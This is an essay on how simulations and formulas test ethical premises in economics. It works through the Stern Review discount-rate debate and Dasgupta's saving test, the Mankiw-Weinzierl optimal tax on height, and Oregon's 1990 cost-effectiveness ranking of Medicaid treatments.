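| *e* | Share of output saved | Left to consume out of 100 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 51.2 | 1.95% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 67.5 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 75.6 | 0.98% |

At *e* = 1, the best plan is to grow at nearly the full rate of return. Since this country can grow only by saving, it has to reinvest almost everything it produces. For about 107 years, its people would consume less than people in a country that starts equally rich and saves 15%. At *e* = 3, they would catch up after about 33 years.

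### When no plan is best

Setting *d* to zero, which seems to treat generations equally, gives a saving share of 100% when *e* = 1. Nobody would then ever consume anything, which is the worst possible result. Yet any share below 100% is worse than a slightly larger one, because the extra growth eventually makes up for the sacrifice and then continues forever. The objective therefore has no best plan.

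This is easy to miss in a simulation, because a program that adds up well-being year by year has to stop somewhere. If it stops after 100 years and lets the country use up all its wealth by then, the best plan is to consume 25% of income in the first year. The figure falls to 2.5% for 1,000 years and 0.25% for 10,000. Every run gives a definite answer, so a user who tried only one horizon would have no reason to suspect that the answer shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

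Koopmans found a similar difficulty with population growth. In his model, extra capital becomes less and less productive, and a best plan exists at *d* = 0 if the objective counts average well-being per head, but not if it gives equal weight to every person in a population that grows without end. Koopmans explains that in the second case it is always better to put off the reward for the first generation's sacrifice a little longer. He concluded that an endless future places "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought", a suggestion he expected to shock welfare economists.

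Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, drew the opposite conclusion in the discussion printed with Koopmans's paper. He said that if the analysis breaks down because the future never ends, economists should give up the assumption of an endless future before they give up an ethical principle. Koopmans replied that shorter horizons bring similar but milder problems. Dorfman, another participant, pointed out that the model left out land and that its capital never wore out. A growing population has less land per person, so he guessed that including land might strengthen the moral case for saving today.

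Economists can identify the missing optimum as a flaw without making a moral judgement, because nobody can follow an instruction to choose the best plan if there isn't one. A saving share of 97.5% is different because that plan exists and nothing in the formula counts against it.

### Dasgupta and the Stern Review

The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, called for strong and immediate action costing about 1% of world output a year. It used *d* = 0.1% and *e* = 1. Dasgupta (2006) argued in *Accounting for well-being* that the recommendation came more from these two numbers than from new findings about the climate.

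He compared it with the work of William Nordhaus, whose model of the climate and the economy, DICE, had long favoured small cuts in emissions at first and larger ones later. Nordhaus also used *e* = 1, but his *d* started at 3% a year. He estimated the damage from one more ton of carbon at about $13, compared with about $310 in the Review. When he reran DICE with the Review's value of *d*, the figure rose to about $150. This sensitivity analysis shows that much of the gap comes from one value premise, the choice of *d*, but not which choice is right.

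Dasgupta tested the Review's numbers in the simple economy with a 4% return. They implied that the present generation should save 97.5% of its output, when Britain was saving about 15%. He called this "patently absurd". The comparison with actual British saving is the weaker part of his case, since people might well save less than they should. The stronger part is an independent check, the judgement that nobody has a duty to live on 2.5% of their income for the benefit of descendants who will be far richer.

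If that judgement is right, the calculation proves that the following four claims cannot all be true:

- Well-being should count almost equally whenever it occurs, so *d* is close to zero.
- A 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, so *e* = 1.
- Saving earns 4% however much people save, and nothing else makes the economy grow.
- The present generation has no duty to live on 2.5% of its income.

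Dasgupta rejected *e* = 1 but largely accepted the Review's value of *d*, because he could find no good reason to care less about people for being born later. In *Discounting Climate Change* (2008), he recommends values of *e* between about 2 and 4, which lower the saving share to between 49% and 24%.

The saving test alone cannot justify this choice, because raising *d* has the same effect. With *e* = 1 and *d* = 2.7%, the share is 32.5%, the same as with *e* = 3 and *d* = 0.1%. The two settings give different results if people are getting poorer, for example if consumption falls by 1% a year. The objective discounts future consumption at the rate *d* + *e g*, which is then 1.7% with the high *d* and −2.9% with the high *e*. A loss next year therefore counts for less than the same loss today under the high *d*, but for more under the high *e*. Anyone who thinks that losses matter more when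 they fall on poorer people has a reason to prefer the high *e*. Dasgupta notes that climate change may leave people in the tropics worse off.

Dasgupta also tests *e* on two people alive today, one living on $360 a year and the other on $36,000. At *e* = 1, taking 1% from the poor person is exactly as bad as taking 1% from the rich one. At *e* = 2 it is as bad as taking 50% from the rich person, and at *e* = 3 as bad as taking 93%. Some readers who think *e* = 3 sensible for saving will find it excessive here. Dasgupta discounts this second judgement because people's views about taking money from the rich also reflect worries about incentives. He may be right, but setting aside the judgement about redistribution while keeping the one about saving shows how much freedom the method allows.

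Evidence about behaviour doesn't narrow the range much. Dasgupta cites an estimate from American consumers that puts *e* between 2 and 4, while *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (Arrow 1995) cites a literature survey that puts it at 1.5 or less. Thomas Schelling observed that rich countries' moral concern about the climate is inconsistent with how little foreign aid they give. Dasgupta replies that rich countries bear a special responsibility for the harm their own emissions cause.

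Even a firm choice of *e* would not determine how much to spend on the climate. A higher value reduces what we owe to richer descendants, but it also gives more weight to the chance that some of them will be very poor. Dasgupta thought the net effect could be to raise or lower spending, and he criticised the Review for not rerunning its model with different values.

### Blaming the economy instead

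The 97.5% figure also depends on the assumption that only saving makes the economy grow. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, objected to this in a reply quoted on Econlib. If technical progress raises output by 3% a year without extra saving, the best growth rate at *e* = 1 is still 3.9%, but saving has to provide only the remaining 0.9%. With a 4% return, that requires saving 22.5% of output. DeLong considered this far from absurd, though he agreed with Dasgupta that the choice of *e* mattered most and that the Review should have tried values from 1 to 5.

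The same arithmetic can make Dasgupta's preferred values look strange. At *e* = 3, the best growth rate is 1.3%, well below the 3% that progress would provide without any saving, so the present generation should run down its wealth. But 3% is a high rate of progress, and the Econlib post expresses doubt that DeLong could defend it. At 1% a year, the Review's values would still require people to save 72.5% of output.

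Dasgupta answers that technical progress of this kind has no place in his model. He counts skills, knowledge and natural resources as wealth along with machines, so any improvement in productivity must come from investment in one of them. He adds that if output could also rise by itself, consumption could grow faster than any constant percentage rate, which no economy has done for long.

Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, traces the problem to the constant return on capital. In Dasgupta's economy, each addition to capital raises output by as much as the one before, whereas in the standard growth model it raises output by less. In the standard model, the long-run saving share can never exceed capital owners' share of output, typically about 30%. When Smith put the Review's values into DICE, which has diminishing returns, the best saving share never rose above 32%. It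 was at most 26% with *e* = 2, the value Stern later said he would have used with hindsight. For the year 2155, the shares were 26% with the Review's values and 21% with Nordhaus's.

This is strong evidence that the figure of 97.5% comes largely from the simple economy. Dasgupta's broad definition of wealth is a poor defence of the constant return. Smith points out that it works only if each kind of capital has a constant return, which is implausible for machines and buildings. Anyone who rejects the Review's ethics because of the saving they imply therefore also has to defend the constant return.

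Dasgupta used such an artificial model because, he says, nobody can track which assumption is responsible for which result in the large climate models, whereas five lines of algebra show exactly what *e* does. That simplicity required a premise about capital that produced much of the shocking result by itself. Smith's runs with DICE avoid this problem because they change one thing at a time and because growth theory explains why the shares stay low.

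Dasgupta and Arrow also offer the defence that an ethical principle should give acceptable answers in any possible economy, including ones that don't exist. Arrow imagines a world where all goods perish and only the first generation can invest, and only once. Each unit it gives up will provide a small benefit every year for ever. If all generations count equally, the endless benefits outweigh any loss to the first generation, so it should give up nearly everything. Diminishing returns in actual factories don't affect this example.

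How much weight a bad result in an imaginary world deserves depends on what *e* and *d* are for. If *e* = 1 is supposed to be the correct view of inequality, the result counts against it, just as an imaginary case can count against any moral principle. But if Stern needed only a workable number for one report about one economy, what the number implies in a realistic model matters far more. People's judgements are probably also less reliable about a world with perishable goods and infinite returns than about a country that resembles their own.

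The Review's values can pass the saving test without ending the argument over how much to spend on the climate. Smith fixed the saving share in DICE at 22% and switched from Nordhaus's ethical values to Stern's later ones, and the recommended emissions cuts were still stronger. Letting the saving share adjust changed those cuts by only about one percentage point on average.

### Discounting the future, or accepting the duty

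The economist Kenneth Arrow used the saving test eleven years before the Stern Review, but he changed *d* rather than *e*. He proposed to "test a rate of discount by observing the savings rate that would be implied". With *d* = 0 the formula becomes *s* = 1/*e*, so at *e* = 1.5 people should save two-thirds of their income. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that *d* must be positive, and very tentatively suggested about 1% a year.

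In the simple economy, however, that doesn't help much. With a 4% return, *d* = 1% and *e* = 1.5, the saving share is still 50%. To lower it to 30% with the same *e*, Arrow would have needed *d* = 2.2%, which would make the well-being of people born a century later count for little more than a tenth as much as ours. His test supports some positive value of *d* if we hold *e* fixed, but it does not lead to the figure he chose.

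Arrow found it reasonable to demand that all generations count equally, but denied that people must always do everything impartial morality asks of them. On this view, which he shares with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, each generation may give itself extra weight as long as it treats all later generations alike. Each generation also knows that the next will favour itself, and controls only how much wealth to pass on. Arrow reports that generations then save much as they would under an ordinary constant discount rate, though none of them values the future that way.

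This gives the positive *d* a moral basis, but it is harder to apply to the climate. Dasgupta objects that such permissions belong to private life, and that a public official who used them would let self-interest into a decision that affects everyone. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers may agree on a zero rate because they overlook reasons of Arrow's kind. He also discusses Derek Parfit's objection that these reasons do not justify discounting grave harms. Being allowed to spend my money on my own children before a stranger's does not entitle me to poison the stranger's well. Saving less leaves later generations a smaller gift, whereas emissions can seriously harm them.

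One can also keep all the premises and accept that people have a duty to save far more than they do. Ramsey knew in 1928 that his rule required much more saving than anyone would normally suggest, and he did not withdraw it. A defender of this position can point out that the people who find heavy saving absurd are the ones who would have to pay for it, while those who would benefit cannot yet give their view. Roy Harrod, another British economist, called the preference for earlier well-being "a polite expression for rapacity".

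The present generation may be self-interested, which is a good reason to distrust its view of what it can afford to save, but a much weaker defence of saving 97.5% of income. The first generation is the poorest in the simple economy, so an impartial observer who cares about the worst off would also reject a plan that leaves it with 2.5% of its income. Judgements are less certain about rates between that extreme and ordinary saving. Arrow rejects two-thirds, Dasgupta finds 49% far more palatable than 97%, and Smith considers about 30% at least potentially reasonable. The formula can give the value of *e* that corresponds to each of these rates, but it cannot show how much saving can fairly be demanded of the present generation.

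## Optimal income tax and the tax on height

A sum of well-being can also guide redistribution among people alive at the same time. An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises the total. But taxes discourage work, which leaves less to share. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) worked out which income tax best balances these two effects. The theory won him a Nobel prize, and it turned out to imply that tall people should pay more tax than short people who earn the same.

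### A government that sees only income

In Mirrlees's model, people have the same tastes but differ in ability, *n*, which is what they could produce by working the whole day. A person who works a fraction *y* of the day earns *n* × *y*. The government sees these earnings but not *n* or *y*, so it cannot tell a gifted person who works little from a less able person who works hard. It sets a tax for each level of earnings, and everyone then works as much as suits them. The best tax gives the highest sum of utilities, where a person's utility measures how well off they are.

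A two-person example shows the difficulty. Ann could produce 100 units in a full day and Beth 200. Each has the utility log *x* + log(1 − *y*), one of the forms Mirrlees used, where *x* is consumption and *y* is the fraction of the day spent working. Without taxes, each works half the day, so Ann consumes 50 and Beth 100. A government that knew their abilities and wanted to maximize the sum of their utilities would have Ann work 25% of the day and Beth 62.5%, and let each consume 75. Beth would then be worse off than Ann, because she would have the same consumption and less free time.

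If the government sees only earnings, this plan fails. Beth can earn 25 in an eighth of the day, pass for Ann and still collect 75. Together they would then produce 50, and the government would owe them 150. A workable tax has to let Beth keep enough of her extra earnings to make the extra work worthwhile.

Mirrlees computed the best tax for six sets of assumptions. In five of them, the marginal rate (the share of an extra pound of earnings that goes in tax) lay between 15% and 39%. In the sixth, where ability varied much more from person to person, it lay between 49% and 60%. According to Econlib, Mirrlees had advised Britain's Labour Party, which for decades set top rates above 80%. He wrote that he had expected the analysis "to provide an argument for high tax rates. It has not done so." He had also expected a rather high minimum income for people without work, but in the model virtually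 everyone worked.

The result surprised Mirrlees because he wanted less inequality and had thought that a steep income tax would be a good way to achieve it. Nobody needs a moral opinion about a marginal rate of 60% apart from its effects on people, so he had little reason to defend his guess when the calculation gave a different answer. He did have reasons to doubt some of the assumptions about behaviour. People cannot always find work when they want it, and many highly skilled people enjoy their jobs, so a high tax might not discourage them much. The results were also sensitive to the distribution of ability in the population. Later economists did not all agree on the shape of the tax. In *Optimal Income Taxation*, Heathcote and Tsujiyama (2016) cite Mirrlees in support of a flat rate, and Emmanuel Saez's 2001 work in support of marginal rates that are highest at the bottom and the top.

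Mirrlees concluded that income tax is a weak tool against inequality and that governments should look for others. One of his suggestions was to estimate people's ability directly, for example with an I.Q. test, and tax them on that.

### Using height as a clue

Height is easier to measure than ability. If every able person were tall like Beth and every less able person short like Ann, the government could charge Beth 50 for being tall and give the money to Ann. Beth could not avoid the charge by working less. She would choose to work 62.5% of the day, Ann would choose 25%, and each would consume 75, exactly as if the government could see their abilities.

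Real height is a much poorer clue, but Mankiw and Weinzierl (2010), in *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, calculated that it is still good enough to matter. They used an American survey with the heights and wages of 1,738 white men in their thirties who worked full time in 1996. Men of 73 inches or more earned an average of $17.28 an hour, 16% more than the $14.84 earned by men of 69 inches or less. They treated the hourly wage as a measure of ability and sorted the men into 18 wage levels and three height groups. They then computed the taxes that maximise the sum of utilities, both for a government that ignores height and for one that uses it.

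| Yearly income | Tax if short (69 inches or less) | Tax if medium (70 to 72) | Tax if tall (73 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −$7,992 | −$4,882 | −$4,319 |
| $50,000 | $1,411 | $5,444 | $5,976 |
| $100,000 | $31,035 | $34,134 | $35,154 |

Under the optimal height tax, a tall man earning $50,000 pays about $4,500 more than a short man with the same income. Short men as a group receive a transfer worth 13.4% of their average income. Mankiw and Weinzierl estimate that taxing by height would benefit society as much as a 0.19% increase in national income, or about $24 billion in 2008, though this applies a result for white men in their thirties to the whole economy.

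The transfer to short men stays above 11% of their income in all the sensitivity tests, which vary how fast extra money loses value and how strongly people respond to taxes. Some details of the table do depend on the set-up. Most of the $4,500 falls between 69 and 70 inches, where one inch costs a man $4,033, because the model divides everyone into three groups. A finer division would presumably smooth out this jump. A reader found an error in one expression in early 2025, and Mankiw and Weinzierl correct it in a *Corrigendum* and report that none of their results change.

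The model sets the tax using the correlation between height and earnings, regardless of why tall men earn more. One group of economists credits the confidence that tall teenagers gain, and another credits good nutrition in early childhood, which helps both height and intelligence.

### The argument premise by premise

The case for the tax runs as follows:

1. The best tax is the one that leads to the highest sum of utilities, and nothing else counts for or against it.
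2. An extra dollar adds more utility when a person has less to spend.
3. The government cannot see ability, and taxing income discourages work.
4. Tall people have a higher earning ability on average, and taxing them will not make them shorter.
5. A height tax costs little to run and has no serious side effects.
6. So tall people should generally pay more than short people with the same income.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second and third are hard to give up because most economic arguments for and against redistribution rely on them, and good evidence supports the fourth. Making the objective more egalitarian does not avoid the tax because, as Mankiw and Weinzierl note, a height tax follows from any objective that depends only on people's utilities and gives more weight to those who are worse off. They leave readers to choose between advocating the tax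 and rejecting, or at least seriously amending, the utilitarian approach. In an email that Econlib quotes, Mankiw explains that he and Weinzierl do not advocate the tax and mean it as a challenge to utilitarianism.

The first premise does not distinguish height from sex or race. Mankiw and Weinzierl avoid sex and race because people have been discriminated against on those grounds, but the objective does not take that history into account unless it affects someone's utility. In 1971, Mirrlees had already mentioned age, address and colour as possible signs of earning power before settling on income as the natural one. As long as economists simulated governments that could observe only income, their calculations could not produce a tax that depended on height, and the first premise looked less controversial than it was.

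### Accepting the tax

A utilitarian can accept a tax on height. Nobody earns their height, and Mirrlees thought it greatly desirable to offset the advantages people get from their genes and families. Ordinary progressive taxes already move money from tall to short people, because tall people earn more. When the government in the model ignores height, short men still receive transfers from taller men equal to 5.7% of their average income. Governments also pay benefits to disabled people, partly because disability makes it harder to earn a living, and Mankiw and Weinzierl compare the height tax to disability insurance.

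The comparison with disability is weaker than it looks, because a disability limits what a particular person can do, whereas height is linked to earnings only on average. Some tall men earn very little. In the simulation, a tall man on the lowest wage, $2.88 an hour, has $886 a year less to spend than he would if the government ignored height, while a short man on $63.53 an hour pays about $2,600 less in tax. The sum of utilities still rises, because short men are more often poor, but the lowest-paid tall man has a complaint that defenders of disability benefits don't have to answer.

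Defenders of the tax could also say that it seems wrong only because it is unfamiliar. Mankiw and Weinzierl report that most people either recoil from the idea or laugh at it, and laughter is poor evidence that a tax is unjust. But they also describe an equally strange case, in which height predicts ability so closely that a height tax could replace much of the income tax and leave everyone better off, including the tall. They suspect that most people would be comfortable with that tax. If they are right, people object to making tall people worse off for the sake of short ones, and familiarity would not remove that objection. They did not ask anyone, however, so this is still a guess.

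### A cost the model left out

One way to keep the objective and reject the tax is to dispute the fifth premise. A government that taxes height might go on to collect and use more and more personal information. Mankiw and Weinzierl doubt this, since governments already adjust taxes for marriage, children and disability. They also set aside the possibility that parents would feed their children less well to keep them short.

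Practical costs are a better argument against introducing the tax than Mankiw and Weinzierl allow. The whole gain is 0.19% of national income, so modest side effects could cancel it. But someone who rejects the tax only because of these costs should support it if they fall. People who think it unfair to tax a man for being tall would still object if measuring him became cheaper, because for them the missing premise is about value.

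### Equal treatment

The obvious candidate is horizontal equity, the principle that a tax should treat equals equally. On this view, two people who each earn $50,000 should pay the same tax because they can afford the same tax. The first premise gives this principle no independent weight. The economist Louis Kaplow has asked why society should give up large gains for its average member to preserve equal treatment within an arbitrarily chosen group. The gains here are not very large, but he is right that the principle needs a account of who counts as equal. An income tax also treats two people of equal ability differently if one works longer hours.

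Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, try to build equal treatment into the theory. In their approach, a government no longer has to maximise a sum of utilities. It gives each person a weight, the value society places on an extra dollar for that person, and judges small tax reforms by adding up the weighted gains and losses. The weights can reflect fairness as well as need. To discourage taxes on characteristics such as height, the government gives a weight of one to the group that pays the higher rate and zero to the group that pays the lower rate. It may then tax the groups differently only if this benefits the group that pays more.

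Requiring that a height tax leave nobody worse off than under the best ordinary income tax would abolish almost all of it. Mankiw and Weinzierl searched for a version that meets this requirement and found one that charges men of medium height an average of $4.15 a year. The requirement therefore removes the unwelcome result and keeps most of the existing tax formulas.

Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge, however, that their method judges only small changes and cannot rank two very different tax systems if no small change would improve either. They also had to let the weights depend on which reform the government is considering to make equal rates come out best. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, objects that such weights lead to contradictory judgements. If Sher is right, equal treatment may still be the missing value,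 but adjusting the weights is not a satisfactory way to add it.

### Whether people deserve what they earn

A more radical reply is that the tall man's income belongs to him. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have fairly, so the state may not take it merely to make others better off. This rules out the height tax, but also most other redistribution. Equal treatment still allows a progressive income tax, because people with the same income pay the same amount.

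The two objections therefore have different consequences, and disliking the height tax does not show which of them a person holds. Mankiw uses the tax to argue against redistribution in general. In a passage quoted in *Mankiw on Morality*, he compares a moral philosophy to a dinner that your mother makes you finish, with the height tax as the awful vegetable. Someone who favours redistribution on utilitarian grounds does have to accept the height tax, but someone who values both redistribution and equal treatment can reject it.

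In *Popular acceptance of inequality due to innate brute luck*, Weinzierl (2017) surveyed Americans about simplified, hypothetical cases in which people's outcomes differed because of luck they were born with. The standard theory recommends equalising such outcomes completely, but a large share of respondents resisted this. A similar share preferred the old principle that people should pay according to the benefit they get from the state, rather than the principle that a dollar matters less to the rich. Those who resisted equalising most strongly were also more likely to prefer the benefit principle. Weinzierl infers that many Americans regard income before tax as at least partly deserved, unless someone shows otherwise.

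This counts against the first premise as a description of what the public values. It is weaker evidence that the premise is wrong, because many people can share a mistake, and people who have benefited from luck have an interest in thinking they deserve what they gained. It also doesn't show how much of the discomfort with a height tax comes from beliefs about what people deserve and how much comes from a belief in equal treatment.

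### Refutation or discovery

The same table of taxes can be read as refuting the objective or as showing what justice requires. Reflective equilibrium allows either reading, so the choice depends on how well supported the premises are compared with the judgement that the taxes are unjust.

The height tax would be a discovery if people had strong reasons for the first premise that did not depend on its familiar results, and if their objection faded once they understood the argument and set aside the tax's novelty. They would also have to accept that a badly paid tall man may lose money so that short men gain on average. The tax would be a refutation if the objection remained and rested on a principle that gave acceptable answers in other cases. Equal treatment could plausibly be that principle if it can explain why a disabled person and a healthy person with the same income do not count as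 equals.

On balance, the refutation has the better case, but only against the claim that nothing matters except utilities. The objection explains a specific person's specific complaint, and economists often chose the sum of utilities because it was standard and easy to work with. In *What has the optimal taxation paradigm taught us?*, Allègre (2025) observes that people usually have firmer views about the tax rates a model recommends than about the model's parameter for how much society cares about equality. *Mankiw on Morality* likewise recommends starting from concrete cases and generalising cautiously. Its author thinks that all taxation then looks a lot like theft, so people who start from concrete cases can also disagree.

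## Oregon's 1990 ranking of medical treatments

Mankiw and Weinzierl needed only a few premises to derive the height tax, and they had good evidence for most of the factual ones. When Oregon officials used a formula to rank medical treatments in 1990, they relied on many more premises and much weaker evidence. Their list put capping a damaged tooth next to life-saving operations. Almost everyone thought this was a mistake, but experts disagreed about which premise had caused it.

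Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, describes how Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants in 1987 to save money, and then refused to fund a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. After the public outcry, legislators wanted a method they could defend. In 1989 they voted to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, about 118,000 more people, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A Health Services Commission of five physicians, a public health nurse, a social services worker and four consumers would rank all treatments. The legislature would pay for as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

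### The formula and its figures

The commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and the removal of the appendix. By Baker's account, it reduced many thousands of possible combinations to about 1,600. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) gives the formula:

cost per healthy year = *c* / (*Y* × (*Q*₁ − *Q*₀))

Here *c* is the cost of treating one patient and *Y* is the number of years the benefit lasts. *Q*₁ and *Q*₀ are the patient's average quality of life with and without treatment, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Treatments with a lower cost per healthy year rank higher.

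The commission's own example is a heart attack:

| State after five years | Quality of life | Chance if treated | Chance if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Chest pain | 0.747 | 30% | 30% |
| Shortness of breath | 0.682 | 30% | 20% |
| Back to former health | 1 | 30% | 20% |

Multiplying each quality score by its probability and adding the results gives 0.7287 with treatment and 0.5605 without, a gain of 0.1682. The typical patient is 46 and can expect to live to 75, so the gain lasts 29 years and amounts to 4.88 healthy years. The treatment costs $32,500, or $6,663 per healthy year gained.

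The quality scores came from a telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians rated health problems from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Oregon's doctors estimated most outcomes from experience, because there were few conclusive studies and very little was known about untreated patients. Most cost figures came from Medicaid bills, which did not always match a cost to the right illness. For example, if a patient with depression also needed medicine for poison oak, the medicine could count as a cost of treating depression.

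The ranking was a calculation, not a dynamic simulation, since the commission did not model patients falling ill and recovering over time. But like a simulator's output, it followed from premises that people had chosen, and hardly anyone could have predicted it by reading the survey and the bills. So with a bad result from either, people have to decide which premise to change.

### One operation or 105 teeth

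*The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that dental caps for exposed or nearly exposed pulp ranked at about the same level as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy. In an ectopic pregnancy the embryo grows outside the womb, which can kill the woman. The commission found such rankings so implausible that it never sent the list to the legislature.

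David Eddy, a physician who studied medical decisions, thought critics had overlooked the costs. In his comparison, which Baker reports, one operation for ectopic pregnancy cost as much as capping 105 teeth. Invented round figures show how a cap and the operation can tie in the ranking. Suppose a cap costs $40 and the operation costs $4,200. The operation gives a woman 35 more healthy years. The cap prevents discomfort that would have lowered someone's quality of life by a twelfth for four years, or a third of a healthy year in total.

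- Operation: $4,200 / 35 = $120 per healthy year
- Cap: $40 / (4 × 1/12) = $120 per healthy year

The formula counts 35 healthy years whether the state spends $4,200 to save one woman or to cap 105 teeth. That is $120 per healthy year, close to the $122 that Baker gives for removing an appendix.

The list shocked people partly because they expected it to rank treatments "from the most important to the least important", as the law had asked. Nobody thinks a tooth is as important as a life, but the formula measures how much health a dollar buys, so a cheap treatment can rank high even if it does each patient little good. Eddy also defended the list by arguing that the analysis would be pointless if people already knew what should come first.

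### The rule of rescue and the quality of the data

David Hadorn, a physician who had advised the commission, blamed the objective. He argued in 1991 that even perfect data would have produced an unacceptable list, because cost-effectiveness ignores the rule of rescue, the widely felt duty to save an identifiable person from death even if the same money would do more measurable good elsewhere. The anger over Coby Howard is an example. In Hadorn's view, relieving 105 people of a toothache does not make up for letting one woman die, whatever the total benefit.

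In the same year, Eddy asked whether cost-effectiveness analysis had failed, and he put much of the blame on how Oregon carried it out. Baker's summary mentions categories that were too broad and mistakes about how well treatments work and how long their benefits last. A letter replying to Eddy, *Cost Containment in Oregon* (1991), adds faulty cost data and imprecise definitions of health states.

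Eddy agreed that the formula left out something valuable but thought it could be added. He proposed new survey questions to measure "vicarious utility", the satisfaction people feel when others get the care they need. Rescue would then count as one more benefit in the total. Baker doubts that the public could answer such questions, which seem even harder than the original ones.

### Duhem's point

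Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, explained in 1906 why a bad result cannot settle a dispute like this by itself. Physicists need many other assumptions to derive a prediction from a hypothesis, so they never test the hypothesis alone. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment showing that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which seemed to refute the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem replied that the experiment refuted only the combination of that theory with assumptions about how the particles behave, so a physicist could keep the theory and give up one of those assumptions.

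The tie between the tooth and the operation depended on at least six premises:

1. Medicaid should cover treatments in order of their cost per healthy year.
2. Small gains to many people can add up to as much as one person's life.
3. The survey scores measure how bad each health problem is.
4. The doctors' estimates of outcomes are right.
5. The cost figures are right.
6. Patients within each pair are similar enough for one average to describe them.

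Hadorn rejected the first two, and Eddy mostly doubted the other four. One can also keep all six and accept the tie, as a utilitarian can accept the height tax.

To narrow down which premise is wrong, someone has to change one premise at a time or check it separately. Suppose a dental study found that a cap relieves only half as much discomfort as the doctors had thought. Its cost per healthy year would double to $240, and it would fall below the operation without any change to the objective. If a dentist then offered caps for $20, the tie would return. Better data can change how many teeth are worth as much as a life, but the objective implies that there is always some such number. People who would accept the trade at 1,000 teeth but not at 105 are disputing the figures, while those who would refuse it at any number are rejecting the objective. Oregon's list would have upset both groups,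 so we can't tell from the outcry alone which premise most people rejected.

### Checking the suspects

Some of the survey scores look wrong even without new evidence. Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma lowered quality of life by 0.114, less than the 0.215 reduction for being overweight or having acne. The commission suspected that respondents had thought of ordinary fainting. Robert Kaplan, who designed the original version of the survey, had found a reduction of 0.407 for the same item.

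The formula also adds the reductions together. Being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls counts for 0.560, stomach aches and vomiting for 0.370, and needing help to eat or use the toilet for 0.106. These add up to 1.036, so a patient with all three problems scores slightly worse than dead, and keeping that patient alive would count as a harm.

*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared four versions of the list with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data and with estimates from published economic studies. It used rank correlations, which are +1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

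| List | Correlation with Oregon's own data | Correlation with published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | +0.99 | −0.08 |
| 1991 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| 1992 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 1993 | −0.03 | +0.24 |

The figure of +0.99 shows that the 1990 list ranked treatments by the state's own data, so it passes verification. The figure of −0.08 shows that these data had essentially no relation to what economists had found elsewhere. This strongly supports Eddy's complaint about the data and makes the 1990 list a poor test of cost-effectiveness as an objective. The objective could still be flawed, because a list based on accurate data might also conflict with the rule of rescue.

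Different definitions of cost and benefit may explain some of the mismatch. Baker notes that Oregon did not discount future benefits or subtract the later medical costs that a treatment avoids, both of which Eddy had done in a study of cervical screening. When the commission's subcommittees ranked treatments for mental illness and addiction using three definitions of cost, they got three lists that bore no resemblance to one another.

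The judgement that the list was wrong can also be mistaken. Baron and Ubel asked 70 people on the internet to rate how much good 16 treatments did, taking their cost into account. Each person then saw a list based on their own ratings, so bad medical data could not explain why 47 of the 70 wanted to change it. They tended to move up treatments that were expensive or very beneficial. Baron and Ubel think that people consider cost when they give a number, but mostly look at the benefit when they compare items on a list. However, the average correlation between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up was only 0.11. The rule of rescue would also lead people to move up expensive treatments that save lives.

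Baron and Ubel's other explanation is that rating scales exaggerate minor problems. In an earlier survey, people gave an average score of 92 out of 100 to life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts mildly about once a month. By that score, the cyst is about a twelfth as bad as death, so curing 12 people of it would count about as much as saving a life. Similarly, in Oregon's survey, wearing glasses lowers quality of life by 0.055, so freeing 19 people from glasses would count for more than saving one person who would live equally long in perfect health.

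A different survey question might avoid this. Someone who rates a condition as halfway between death and health may still prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it, which implies a score of at least 0.75. Some researchers therefore ask people directly how many cures are worth as much as one life saved. The answers could partly reflect the importance people attach to rescue. This makes Hadorn's and Eddy's diagnoses harder to separate, because the same low priority for lifesaving can come from a badly worded question or from a ranking that leaves out something people value.

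### A new rule and many exceptions

For its 1991 list of 709 items, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories. Each member scored every category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to the person needing it and how essential it was to basic care. Acute, potentially fatal conditions that treatment could fully reverse came first, so appendicitis was now near the top. Fillings and other repairs for tooth decay were in the tenth category. Within categories, the commission ranked treatments by how much they improved quality of life, without dividing by cost.

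The members then moved items that seemed out of place. They asked whether each position was reasonable given considerations such as cost, effectiveness, the number of people affected and the effects on public health, but they set no weights for these. In the end, cost had almost no influence. Its correlation with the final ranking was −0.037, by the commission's own analysis.

The categories did correct a premise, by replacing cost per healthy year with a rule that puts saving lives first, much as Hadorn's diagnosis suggested. The rule applied to every treatment, including those nobody had complained about. Moving an item by hand changes only that item. Like the clinic manager's ban on very short visits, it leaves the faulty premise in place.

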